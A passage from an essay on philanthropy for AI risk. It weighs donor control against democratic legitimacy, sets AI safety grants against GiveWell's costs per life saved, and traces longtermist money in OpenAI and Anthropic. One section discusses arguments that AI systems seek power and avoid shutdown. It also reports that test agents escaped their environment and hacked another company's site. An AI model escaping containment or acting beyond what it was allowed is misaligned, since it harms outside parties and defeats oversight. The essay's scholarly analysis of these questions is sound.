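3. Their doctrine therefore appeals to rich people, whose money draws attention away from movements for social change.
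4. So longtermist giving helps to preserve an unjust order, whatever the donors intend.

She points to Ord's and MacAskill's books, which discuss clean energy, geoengineering and international agreements on emissions but no major change to the economic system. She also describes how close donors and thinkers could be. MacAskill advised the FTX Future Fund, which committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, his main organisation, and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which he also advised.

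Chappell answers this kind of criticism by arguing that effective altruists should, by their own principles, support working for systemic change if the evidence suggests it would do more good than the alternatives. Without such evidence, he argues, the critics have no basis for calling it the better option. He also asks why the harms of racism should be impossible to estimate when effective altruists are willing to estimate the harm of human extinction.

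This is a good defence of the principles, but Crary is also making a claim about institutions. People who depend on rich donors for their salaries may weigh the evidence badly, however open their principles are. Her FTX example shows that there was an opportunity for this bias, but not that it changed anyone's conclusions. A doctrine can suit rich people and still succeed for other reasons. If the Stanford Review is right that longtermist money supports a campaign to slow AI down, some donors are willing to hurt an industry they have invested in. Crary could fairly reply that slowing one industry is a much smaller change than the one she wants.

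### Do high stakes excuse the donors?

A bolder defence accepts that the donors' control is undemocratic but holds that the danger justifies it. It relies on high-stakes instrumentalism, the view that undemocratic procedures are permissible when we need them to avoid very harmful errors. In Halstead's stronger version, if every procedure in one set would actually produce a high-stakes error and no procedure in another available set would, we ought to use one from the second set.

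By his account, almost all democratic theorists are committed to this principle, including many who think that democracy is valuable in itself. Thomas Christiano allows undemocratic institutions to protect basic liberal rights and an economic minimum, and John Rawls denied that majorities may violate basic liberties. Many countries already let unelected judges strike down laws. Applied to longtermist donors, the argument is this:

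1. If only an undemocratic procedure would avoid a severe injustice, we ought to use it.
2. If the public controlled the money, it would neglect the risk of an AI takeover, and billions of people might die.
3. If a few well-informed donors control the money, they will avoid this error.
4. So a few well-informed donors ought to control it.

The principle is hard to reject, because the alternative is to let a majority do anything it likes to a minority. It also doesn't depend on longtermism, because the eight billion people alive now are enough to make the stakes high. Halstead defines a high-stakes error as a severe injustice, a violation of somebody's rights, and people who never come to exist may have no rights to violate. Schmidt and Barrett (2023) ask in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* to whom anyone has acted unjustly if there are no future people.

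A different version of the argument does count future people. On this version, an enormous amount of good outweighs most other moral considerations, and choices that affect the very long run put that much good at stake. Schmidt and Barrett discuss how this argument applies to institutions and find that it clashes most sharply with legitimacy. On the usual theories, a state's right to rule comes from people's consent, from fair votes, or from its ability to justify its laws to all reasonable citizens, not from doing a great deal of good. Ross Mittiga argues that emergencies such as climate change extend what a government may legitimately do, but Schmidt and Barrett expect most theorists to disagree. They also warn longtermists that a permanent state of emergency could end in a lasting tyranny.

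The claim that the public would neglect the risk has some support. In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons start from Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose the principles of justice without knowing their place in society. These people would care a lot about existential risk, since they would want earlier generations to have protected them. But voters have little reason to study complicated dangers, and politicians gain most from benefits that arrive before the next election. Porter and Gibbons conclude that the people in the thought experiment would have some reason to allow experiments with other systems rather than make democracy a requirement of justice.

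They don't claim to know that any other system would do better, and Halstead is unsure too. Some evidence also favors democracies. Schmidt and Barrett note that authoritarian governments have poor environmental records. The one systematic attempt they know of to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals finds that democracies score higher, though rich countries are often democracies and may have more to spend on the future. All of this evidence is about governments. Donors don't face elections, so they can plan further ahead, but voters also can't replace them when they turn out to be wrong.

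The argument also holds only if donor control is the only way to avoid the error. Halstead says his principle favours neither a democratic procedure nor an undemocratic one if both would avoid it. So if donors could protect the budget for AI risk while giving other people a say in how to spend it, high-stakes instrumentalism would no longer justify their deciding alone. It could require them to give up control if their own mistakes were likely to cause a disaster that a public body would avoid.

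### Who judges the stakes?

Halstead's principle doesn't cover every donor who believes the stakes are high, because it applies only if the democratic procedure actually produces the error. But nobody can check this in advance, so in practice the decision has to rest on somebody's belief. Marc Andreessen argues in his manifesto that slowing AI down will cause deaths that AI could have prevented. If sincere belief were enough, he would be as justified in speeding AI up as Tallinn is in slowing it down, and whichever of them had more money would get his way.

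Probabilities make this worse. An AI takeover is a risk, not a certainty, so a donor who reasons by expected value will bypass everyone else whenever

Δp × L > D

Here Δp is the fall in the probability of catastrophe due to the donor's control, L is the number of lives at stake, and D is the moral harm of leaving everyone else out, measured in lives. Suppose this harm is as bad as a million deaths, which is surely generous to the critics. With 8 billion lives at stake, the donor's control must lower the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 in 8,000 to outweigh this harm. This would be hard to establish, but outsiders could at least argue about it. With 10^14 lives at stake, a reduction of just over 1 in 100 million is enough. Nobody could measure so small an effect, so a donor's claim to an exception becomes harder for anyone else to check as the number of future lives the donor believes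 are at stake grows.

Judges are the standard example of acceptable undemocratic power, and donors compare badly with them. Judges are appointed through a public procedure, usually publish their reasons, and apply a constitution they didn't write, and higher courts can reverse most of their decisions. A donor can choose the cause, the experts and the grantees without explaining any of these choices. But a research grant doesn't bind people the way a court's ruling does. A donor who decides alone needs very little justification for paying five researchers to study deceptive AI models, but a good deal more for paying to change the law.

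More donors wouldn't necessarily make better decisions. Suppose ten donors are considering a harmful project, and any one of them can pay for it. Each has a 10 percent chance of mistaking it for a good one, independently of the others. The project then has a 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent, chance of going ahead, compared with 10 percent if there were only one donor. Nick Bostrom and two colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. If the ten had to approve the project by majority vote, the chance would fall to about 1 in 7,000. Requiring donors to decide together can therefore matter more than how many there are, at least for projects that could do serious damage.

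Schmidt and Barrett cite the Condorcet jury theorem in support of democratic judgment in general. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time, but if each has a 40 percent chance, that falls to about 2 percent. Voting on AI risk is therefore a good idea only if the voters are competent enough, and a longtermist may doubt that they are. But the experts may not be much better at judging the very long run. Only a few dozen people choose AI safety grants, and if they read the same things and know one another, their errors won't be independent.

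### Voters who don't exist yet

Longtermists can also turn the democratic argument against existing democracies:

1. A democratic decision should represent everyone whom it affects.
2. Decisions about extinction affect future people, and no democracy gives them a vote.
3. So when living voters neglect the far future, their decision isn't fully democratic.
4. Donors who act for future people therefore make up for part of what democracy lacks.

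Schmidt and Barrett take the exclusion of future people seriously, but they describe two difficulties. First, what we do now changes who will be born, so it is unclear whether a decision affects particular future people in the ordinary sense. Second, some theorists would give a voice only to those whom a decision binds, and Ludvig Beckman argues that present governments can't rule future people because those people will be able to repeal our laws. Beckman's argument doesn't apply to extinction or an AI takeover, which nobody could reverse. So the longtermist is probably right that today's voters don't have an exclusive claim to decide on irreversible disasters.

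The fact that future people can't vote doesn't entitle donors to decide for them. If 10^14 future people had one vote each, the 8 billion people alive today would hold about 0.008 percent of the votes, and whoever cast the future people's votes would decide every outcome. Future people can't choose Moskovitz or Tallinn to represent them, tell them what they want or dismiss them for doing it badly. They would presumably want both to exist and to avoid living under a permanent dictatorship, but a policy that makes extinction less likely could make dictatorship more likely, or vice versa.

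Future people's lack of a vote is a better argument for public bodies that speak for them, such as Wales's Future Generations Commissioner, than for leaving the choice to private donors. A public appointee can't know what future people want either, but living citizens can at least demand reasons for the appointee's decisions and call for a replacement.

Schmidt and Barrett also give longtermists reasons to value equality and democracy for their effects. A more equal society probably runs less risk that a rich elite will capture its institutions, and a democracy may find and correct its mistakes faster. They conclude that longtermism is more likely to strengthen this practical case for democracy than to weaken it. Their argument is about how to design institutions and does not defend present donors. A longtermist who agrees with them has a reason to want those donors to share control.

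### Sharing the decision

Donors could share control without handing their money to the Treasury. They could give to a fund that the law restricts to a single cause, such as reducing AI risk. A public body would choose the grants instead of the donors, but voters couldn't redirect the money to roads. Somebody would still have to choose the cause. If Moskovitz and Tuna wrote the restriction, they would still have decided that AI comes before malaria. A legislature could write it instead, perhaps in return for the tax deduction, but donors might give less if it chose a cause they thought unimportant.

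Lechterman proposes vouchers for nonprofits that try to influence public opinion. Every citizen would get vouchers of equal weight to give to organisations they chose, and these organisations could accept nothing else. Rich people could buy more vouchers, but the price per voucher would rise in proportion to the number they bought, so the total cost would grow with the square of that number. A couple who spent $245 million would get about a thousand times as many extra vouchers as someone who spent $245, instead of a million times as many. The scheme would greatly reduce a large donor's influence on public campaigns about AI, but it wouldn't cover a laboratory that only does technical research.

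Saunders-Hastings and Reich suggest milder remedies. Foundations could make more grants without conditions and open their records, and the law could require them to include community representatives on their boards. Saunders-Hastings and Reich wouldn't let a government block gifts that recipients freely accept, because that could take away the recipients' best option. Open records would be especially useful if Anthropic's employees give anonymously through donor-advised funds. Board seats are harder to arrange for AI risk, since it isn't clear which community the representatives should come from.

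A citizens' assembly lets ordinary people make the decision. In 2024 the Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn let a group of 50 residents, chosen largely by lot, decide how to distribute €25 million of her inheritance. An assembly would be poorly placed to compare two proposals for technical research, but much better suited to deciding how many deaths would be acceptable as a result of pausing AI development, a question expertise doesn't settle. Cremer and Kemp want deliberation as well as surveys, because what people say about future generations depends heavily on how researchers frame the question. An American assembly, though, would leave out nearly everyone an AI takeover would threaten, since only about 4 percent of those people are American.

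Grant lotteries reduce the influence of grantmakers' personal taste. Reviewers reject proposals that are weak or dangerous, then draw lots among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded some of its grants this way since 2013. If reviewers can't reliably rank the good proposals, a lottery does little to lower the quality of the projects funded, and it gives an unknown researcher the same chance as a friend of the grantmaker. The donor still decides who may enter, so a lottery for AI safety would do nothing for people who think the money should go elsewhere.

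Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its decisions among several people through what it calls the S-process, short for simulation process. It works like this:

1. Organisations apply, and a panel of recommenders studies the applications.
2. Each recommender estimates, for each organisation, how valuable the next dollar would be at every level of funding. The value usually falls as an organisation receives more.
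3. The recommenders discuss their estimates and revise them.
4. Each funder makes similar estimates about the recommenders, stating how valuable it would be to let each of them direct the next dollar.
5. Software uses all these estimates to simulate how the recommenders would spend the money.
6. The funders look at the results, adjust them if they wish, and settle the final amounts.

In a simplified example, two recommenders, Ana and Ben, take turns giving away $100,000 until they have given $400,000 in total. The table shows how valuable each thinks an organisation's first and second $100,000 would be.

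| Organisation | Ana: first, second | Ben: first, second |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 6 | 8, 5 |
| Y | 7, 3 | 4, 2 |
| Z | 0, 0 | 9, 6 |

Ana gives to X, which she values at 10, and Ben gives to Z, which he values at 9. Now that X has its first $100,000, Ana values another grant to it at only 6, so she gives to Y instead. Ben values a second grant to Z at 6 and one to X at 5, so he gives to Z again. X and Y end up with $100,000 each and Z with $200,000, although Ana thinks Z is worthless. If the fund had averaged their scores, X would have received $200,000, and Y and Z $100,000 each.

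An organisation can therefore do well with a single enthusiastic supporter, which helps unusual ideas get funded despite a cautious majority. It also makes harmful projects easier to fund than under a majority vote, although the discussion and the funders' final check may catch some of them. The process makes the fund less dependent on Tallinn's own judgment, but the funders still choose how much to trust each recommender and have the last word. One test of how much of that control they are willing to share is whether they would give panel seats to people who doubt that AI risk should come first.

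## Does putting AI risk first make the poor worse off?

Many people who doubt that AI risk should come first think global poverty should. They think prioritizing AI risk hurts the poor because it spends money that could have saved lives, relies on a theory that can rank lives in rich countries above lives in poor ones, and draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. The claim about money is the easiest to check.

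### Did AI risk take money from global health?

In Daily Maverick's *Longtermism*, the economist Wim Naudé calls longtermism a threat to Africa's development and warns that longtermists would want to divert money from aid. He thinks anyone who cares about future generations should start with today's development problems.

The best evidence concerns Moskovitz and Tuna. In October 2023 their grantmaker committed $300 million over three years to the programmes that GiveWell recommends. It also raised its bar for health grants that year, so a project had to do more good per dollar to qualify. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) attributes the higher bar to a fall in available assets, better projects found by staff, and "shifting allocations in our portfolio". The last reason suggests that health lost money to other causes, though Coefficient doesn't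 say which ones.

The trend then reversed. In December 2025 Coefficient promised GiveWell $175 million for 2026, a little over a tenth of what it expected to give that year. Seven months later it raised the promise to $1 billion (Coefficient Giving, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). It also became willing to pay up to $100 for a year of healthy life, instead of about $50. A vaccination project that provided a healthy year for $80 would now qualify, though it would not have in December. The children such a project would reach are the people who lose when a health budget shrinks.

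Coefficient was rapidly expanding its AI work at the same time, so the AI priority didn't stop health giving from rising in 2026. But 2025 looks worse for global health if Jacobin is right that long-term risks got more than three times as much money. Coefficient also calls the $1 billion a one-off surge. Nobody seems to have published a yearly record of each large donor's giving by cause, and even that wouldn't show what the donors would have done if they had never worried about AI. If a couple means to give away a fixed fortune, whatever they give to AI work eventually reduces what they can give to other causes.

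But the amount available to give isn't fixed. Coefficient expects more money from Good Ventures and other donors, and much of it depends on "some extremely volatile assets". Coefficient doesn't name the assets, but if they include shares in AI companies, money made from AI is helping to pay for mosquito nets.

Coefficient and Good Ventures want to spend their health money sooner because they generally expect that transformative AI, if it goes safely, could make the world so much richer that it needs less aid later. This helps poor people now, but if that wealth never comes, less money will be left for poor people in the 2040s.

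Smaller donors may also have shifted toward AI. GiveWell raised $307 million from donors other than Coefficient in 2024, but had forecast about $421 million. Nobody has shown where the money it had expected went, and GiveWell reports that its total rose by 49 percent in 2025, to $616 million. Singer cites a 2024 survey of about 1,850 effective altruists in which 61 percent would have put the movement's resources into relieving the present suffering of people and animals, and 35 percent into long-term causes. He thinks concern about AI has grown a lot since then.

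### What $100 million buys

Even if AI risk did take money from the poor, the money might have done more good there. The figures that Singer gives for GiveWell, $2.6 billion and 340,000 lives, imply about $7,650 a life, so $100 million saves about 13,000 lives. Suppose that an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, and ignore everyone who might be born later. Spending the $100 million on AI risk then breaks even if

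Δp × 8,000,000,000 = 13,000

where Δp is the fall in the probability of extinction. The answer is about 1.6 in a million.

GiveWell (2019), on a page last updated in October 2026, reports that it has directed more than $3.5 billion and estimates that the money it directed from 2009 through 2025 will avert over 430,000 deaths. That works out to about $8,100 per death averted, which is too high because the $3.5 billion includes grants from 2026 and the estimate of deaths averted doesn't.

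Both averages also include money for programmes whose main benefit isn't saving lives. In 2025 GiveWell directed $427 million and expected to save 86,000 lives, or less than $5,000 per life. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* lists mosquito nets at $5,500 per life saved, and GiveWell estimates $3,500 for vitamin A supplements. The threshold rises to 3.6 in a million at $3,500 per life. A threshold of 1.6 in a million therefore somewhat favours AI risk, and two to four in a million is probably fairer.

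These prices are also estimates. GiveWell (2017) warns that they have many limitations, and it also considers other factors, such as an organisation's track record. When GiveWell and Coefficient compared their methods in 2025, their results were close for GiveWell's grants but differed by a factor of about three for Coefficient's. That gap is large for global health but small compared with disagreements about AI risk.

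An egalitarian may object that the sum treats every life alike. Many philosophers think that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Suppose that the people whom GiveWell helps are among the worst-off tenth of humanity, and that each of their lives counts *w* times as much as anyone else's. It's tempting to multiply the threshold by *w*, but extinction would kill the worst-off tenth as well. The correct threshold is

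Δp = 13,000*w* ÷ [8,000,000,000 × (0.1*w* + 0.9)]

A weight of 10 raises the threshold only about fivefold, and no weight can raise it more than tenfold, to 16 in a million.

Counting future people changes the result far more. The table uses the 10^14 future people from Greaves and MacAskill's example and gives extra weight only to the worst-off people alive today.

| Who counts | Weight on the worst off | Fall in extinction risk at which $100M breaks even |
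|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 1 | 1.6 in a million |
| People alive today | 3 | 4.1 in a million |
| People alive today | 10 | 8.6 in a million |
| 10^14 future people as well | 1 | 1.3 in 10 billion |
| 10^14 future people as well | 10 | 1.3 in a billion |

The last two rows understate the value of the nets, because they leave out any effect that saving 13,000 children has on later generations. Nobody knows how large that effect is.

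None of this depends on who receives the money. Some critics think the recipients matter, because the grants pay researchers who are already well off, mostly in rich countries, and so widen the gap between rich and poor whatever else they do. The usual reply is that a grant's effect on inequality depends on what it achieves. If grants to American virologists had prevented covid-19, the money would have gone to well-off people, but many millions of people in poor countries would have been spared extreme poverty.

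That reply is correct but incomplete, because a project on AI risk is certain to pay its researchers but may achieve nothing, in which case it has only transferred money to them. Inequality is also a poor measure of what the poor stand to lose, since there would be no inequality if everybody died.

So the dispute depends on how likely AI is to cause extinction. If the chance is one in ten, $100 million has to remove only about one part in 61,000 of the risk to match GiveWell. If it is one in 100,000, the same money has to remove about a sixth of the risk, which is hard to believe of any grant that size. But if the calculation includes 10^14 future people, removing one part in 76,000 would be enough even at the lower probability.

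### Is there good reason to expect a catastrophe?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, attacks one of the two main arguments for thinking that AI could destroy humanity. The argument starts from the observation that power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Power would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
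2. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to seek power.
3. Many are likely to seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Only the last claim implies a catastrophe, and it doesn't follow from the others. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To cause a catastrophe, an AI system would have to care so little about humanity that it was willing to disempower us to achieve its goals.

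Defenders reply that training often gives AI systems goals their designers didn't intend. For example, an agent that researchers rewarded for opening chests learned to pursue keys for their own sake and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts such cases but thinks they involve simple systems and small errors. A system that put slightly too much weight on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. He also told GPT-4o, a language model already well behind the best, to imagine it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

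This test is weak evidence, because a model can give the right answer in a conversation and still act badly when working toward a goal. Singer mentions OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked another company's site. Those agents could presumably have explained why hacking is wrong. But the incident is very far from an attempt to disempower humanity, so it doesn't establish the third claim either.

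Thorstad is more convincing about the mathematics. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain sense, keeping options open is better for most possible goals. In a simplified case, an agent can shut down, which leads to one state, or enter a room with three other states. If we assign the agent's values to the four states at random, its favourite will be in the room three times out of four, so most such agents avoid shutdown.

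Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland has 30 states, the same reasoning implies that 30 agents out of 33 will go there for good. If that is right, the danger is easy to fix. If it's absurd, because a clever agent would see that all the sheep are much alike, then we can't learn much about what agents will do by counting states. Developers also don't assign values at random, just as a person who helps an old lady across the road doesn't avoid harming her by luck.

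Thorstad concludes that doubts like these may make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes. But an argument for a catastrophe can fail without the catastrophe being very unlikely, and he doesn't estimate the probability. Suppose he persuades someone to lower their estimate from one in ten to one in 1,000. If we count only people alive today, $100 million would then have to remove about one part in 600 of the risk. AI safety has received roughly $890 million so far, by the fullest count, and at that rate the money would need to have removed about 1.5 percent of the risk. That standard is demanding, but a reasonable person could believe that the field has met it.

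Longtermists who count 10^14 future people could accept almost all of Thorstad's paper and still prefer funding AI safety to funding bed nets, but they would have to rely on changes in risk that are too small to measure.

### Are lives in rich countries worth more?

The second complaint is about the moral theory, and critics nearly always illustrate it with the passage from Beckstead's dissertation. Naudé quotes the passage as something a longtermist "declared" and leaves out the start of the sentence. Beckstead (2013) wrote that the claim about rich countries "now seems more plausible to me", other things being equal.

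The passage comes from an introductory section on why it would matter if Beckstead's argument about the far future were correct. Most of the value of a good deed would then lie in its ripple effects, the long chain of consequences that follow from it. Beckstead gives examples of how this could change our priorities. He now considers reducing suffering on factory farms less important than he used to, because he thinks it has few ripple effects. He mentions innovation and productivity because he thinks they may give a life saved in a rich country larger ripple effects than one saved in a poor country.

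Beckstead qualifies all this heavily. By "important" he means only good or bad for the world as a whole, and he explicitly sets aside questions of justice and special obligations. He doesn't have "great confidence" in his main thesis and doesn't investigate the empirical questions at any length. *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, his outline of the project, adds that if his assumptions about value are too strong, health in the developing world becomes more pressing.

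Beckstead's career doesn't suggest indifference to the poor either. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, records that Beckstead had been director of research at Giving What We Can and a summer analyst at GiveWell. If he has commented publicly on the passage since, his comment hasn't become part of the debate.

Defenders put most weight on the phrase "other things being equal", since saving a life costs far more in rich countries. If it costs $1 million there and $5,500 with bed nets in a poor country, saving the life in the rich country would have to be worth about 180 times as much before the donor should switch. This defence is weaker than it looks, because average incomes in the richest countries are roughly a hundred times those in the poorest. If ripple effects rose in step with income, they would cancel much of the difference in cost.

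A better reply comes from elsewhere in the dissertation, where Beckstead distinguishes speeding up the world's development from changing its direction, and argues that direction matters most. He notes that if Thomas Edison hadn't invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later. More innovation and more productive workers mostly make things happen sooner, so by his own standard they are a poor reason to rank one life above another. And if inequality makes the world less stable, favouring rich countries could push it in a worse direction.

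Critics are right that Beckstead's approach could rank rich patients above poor ones. It would do so if the ripple effects were large enough, unless some principle of justice prevented it, and he leaves that principle for others to supply. But Naudé names no grant that moved money from poor patients to rich ones for this reason, and the billion dollars for GiveWell is going to places like Burkina Faso and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

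### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

The bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues argue in *Beyond the robot apocalypse* that predictions of doom attract too much attention. They say algorithmic bias, lost creative work and invasions of privacy look trivial beside human annihilation, so people stop worrying about them, which hurts communities that are already disadvantaged. The editors of *Nature* made a similar complaint in 2023, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

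Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with three online experiments on 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Two experiments recruited only Americans, and the third recruited equal numbers of Americans and Britons. Some participants read five news headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely the harms are within ten years, and how serious they would be.

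Headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table compares ratings of present harms by people who saw these headlines with ratings by the control group. P is the chance of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi corrected the P values shown because they had registered 69 hypotheses, some of which would look significant by luck.

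| Rating of present harms | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (P below 0.01), Study 1 | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 (P = 0.37), Study 2 | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Seriousness if they happen (1–10) | −0.42 (P = 0.051), Study 2 | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

Only one of the six results suggests distraction, and its p-value is just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The effect didn't recur in Study 3, whose result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. So reading a few headlines about extinction probably has little effect on how seriously people take present harms. In every group in Study 3, people rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

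Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found something similar when they tested campaign messages. Warnings of extinction had not produced sustained public action, they report, and concern rose more when messages dealt with jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI, so they have an interest in which messages work, but their result gives even people who mainly fear extinction a reason to talk about present harms.

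The critics, however, worry mainly about institutions. A survey respondent can rate every danger highly, but ministers have limited time and foundations have limited money. Participants also answered after seeing a single set of headlines, whereas the public has heard such warnings for years. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Foundations do still fund work on present harms, and ten of them launched Humanity AI two years after the extinction warnings of 2023.

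Hoes and Gilardi also surveyed nobody in poor countries, so their experiments provide no evidence about people there. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither fear of extinction nor the usual list of present harms captures what AI may do in the global South, and points to the misinformation that Kenya suffered even before large language models. A Kenyan voter could be worse off because officials in London and Washington spend their time on other risks, even if the British and American public worries about misinformation as much as before.

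## Did money meant to reduce AI risk help build the leading AI companies?

People who feared an AI takeover put money into DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic when all three were small, and they mostly said so at the time. It is much harder to tell whether their money made advanced AI arrive sooner, because commercial investors later put in far more.

### What the OpenAI grant bought

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced that it would give OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than two years old, $10 million a year for three years (Open Philanthropy 2017). In return, Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversaw its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the research it funded. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems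 do what people intend), early analysis of policy problems and good basic research.

Open Philanthropy reasoned that a funder worried about AI should get close to the few organisations that were trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the technology and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. It also forecast that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that only studied the risks, and this forecast has held up well.

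Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money didn't matter much to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else from the deal, the public backing of a leading AI safety funder. Open Philanthropy hoped that OpenAI, as a respected laboratory, would lend legitimacy to people who worried about AI risk. Both effects may have occurred, but they are hard to measure.

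Open Philanthropy disclosed in its grant announcement that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who advised it, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, the year Karnofsky left OpenAI's board, and Anthropic later hired him, as Fortune (2025) reported. These personal ties are a good reason to distrust the funder's judgment of the grant, but we can't know from them whether someone without such ties would have judged it differently.

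Open Philanthropy said it would later ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. There is little public evidence either way. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in 2021 and was one of the directors who dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He was back within days, and she left the board. The safety-minded directors had the formal power to dismiss him but could not keep him out when the staff and investors opposed them.

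### Who owned Anthropic's early shares?

Jaan Tallinn invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in 2014, and later in Anthropic. According to Ámbito's *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna*, he says he invests in such companies mainly to influence their decisions, not for the return. Anthropic announced in 2021 that he had led its first large investment round, with Dustin Moskovitz and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also taking part. The table uses figures from *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains*, by Singh, and leaves out some rounds and the large separate investments by Amazon and Google.

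| Date | Amount raised | Valuation | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $124M | $461M | Jaan Tallinn |
| 2022 | $580M | $3B | Sam Bankman-Fried |
| 2023 | $450M | $4.5B | Spark Capital |
| Late 2023 | Over $750M | About $18B | Menlo Ventures |
| Early 2025 | $3.5B | Over $60B | Lightspeed |
| Late 2025 | $13B | $183B | Iconiq |
| Early 2026 | $30B | $380B | GIC and Coatue |

Tallinn invested a total of $60 million in Anthropic's first two funding rounds. Ámbito puts his stake at 1.15 percent after the private round of May 2026 and its value at $21 billion on the day the company listed, 350 times what he paid. Mint's *Who is Jaan Tallinn?*, drawing on CNBC, reported before the listing that his exact stake was undisclosed. If Ámbito is right, his shares were worth nearly $23 billion at the 3 December price, about 30 times the total of all itemised AI safety grants from the past two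 decades. He may have to wait up to a year to sell them.

FTX's stake in Anthropic was larger but was later sold. FTX paid $500 million for it. The American Bankruptcy Institute dates the purchase to 2021, although the funding round that Bankman-Fried led seems to have closed in 2022. Fortune reports that the stake sold for $884 million, but according to The Block, that price covered only two thirds of it, so the whole stake was worth about $1.3 billion. The money went to repay FTX's customers. The biggest buyer was a company tied to Mubadala, an investment fund of the Abu Dhabi government, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. Longtermist investors could not ensure that the shares stayed with people who shared their worries about AI.

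The size of Moskovitz and Tuna's stake in Anthropic isn't public. To avoid profiting personally, they moved it in 2025 into a nonprofit they haven't named, according to a spokesperson's statement to the New York Times cited by the Associated Press. That removes one motive for wanting Anthropic to do well. But if the nonprofit pays for causes the couple cares about, those causes still gain whenever Anthropic's shares rise.

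### Has the money come back round?

Critics describe a loop in which people concerned about AI fund a company, the company creates fortunes, and the fortunes pay for more work on AI risk. TNW warned that independent scrutiny of the most advanced AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Some steps in this loop are much better documented than others.

| Link | What is documented | What critics have to infer |
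|---|---|---|
| Concern about AI funds a company | Tallinn and Bankman-Fried led Anthropic's first two rounds | Anthropic would have been much weaker without them |
| The company creates fortunes | The market price of the shares | The owners can sell at anything like that price |
| The fortunes fund work on AI risk | Pledges, and Moskovitz and Tuna's transfer | How much of the money goes to AI risk, and when |
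| The work helps the company | Friendships, shared donors and moves between jobs | Grantees go easy on the company or make its products easier to sell |

Very little money made from investments in AI companies has yet gone back into grants to reduce AI risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund made its $144 million of grants before Tallinn could sell any Anthropic shares on the stock market. Coefficient's roughly $7 billion came overwhelmingly from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune, according to TNW. FTX's Anthropic shares were no longer available to fund such grants once the exchange went bankrupt.

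The return flow could soon be very large, though. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI will create $370 billion in charitable assets, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. If donors gave away a tenth of that each year, charities would receive $37 billion. About 2 percent of that annual sum would equal all the itemised AI safety grants since 2005. Jeff Kaufman told Transformer that if AI shares collapsed, charities could keep what Anthropic's employees had already given them, unlike in the FTX case, because the employees earned their shares legitimately.

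The loop can also make a few people very rich, even if they keep all their promises. Anthropic's seven founders were worth about $20 billion each at the listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026). A founder who gives away 80 percent of that would still have about $4 billion.

Anthropic's founders can give away their money without giving up control of the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, a company owned by the founders will hold a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits. The founders could donate every other share they own and keep those votes. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects most of the board. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the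 founders and employees together can overrule the trust. For someone worried about power, the special share matters more than Tallinn's 1.15 percent.

### Why fund what you fear?

The case for backing a safety-minded developer runs roughly like this:

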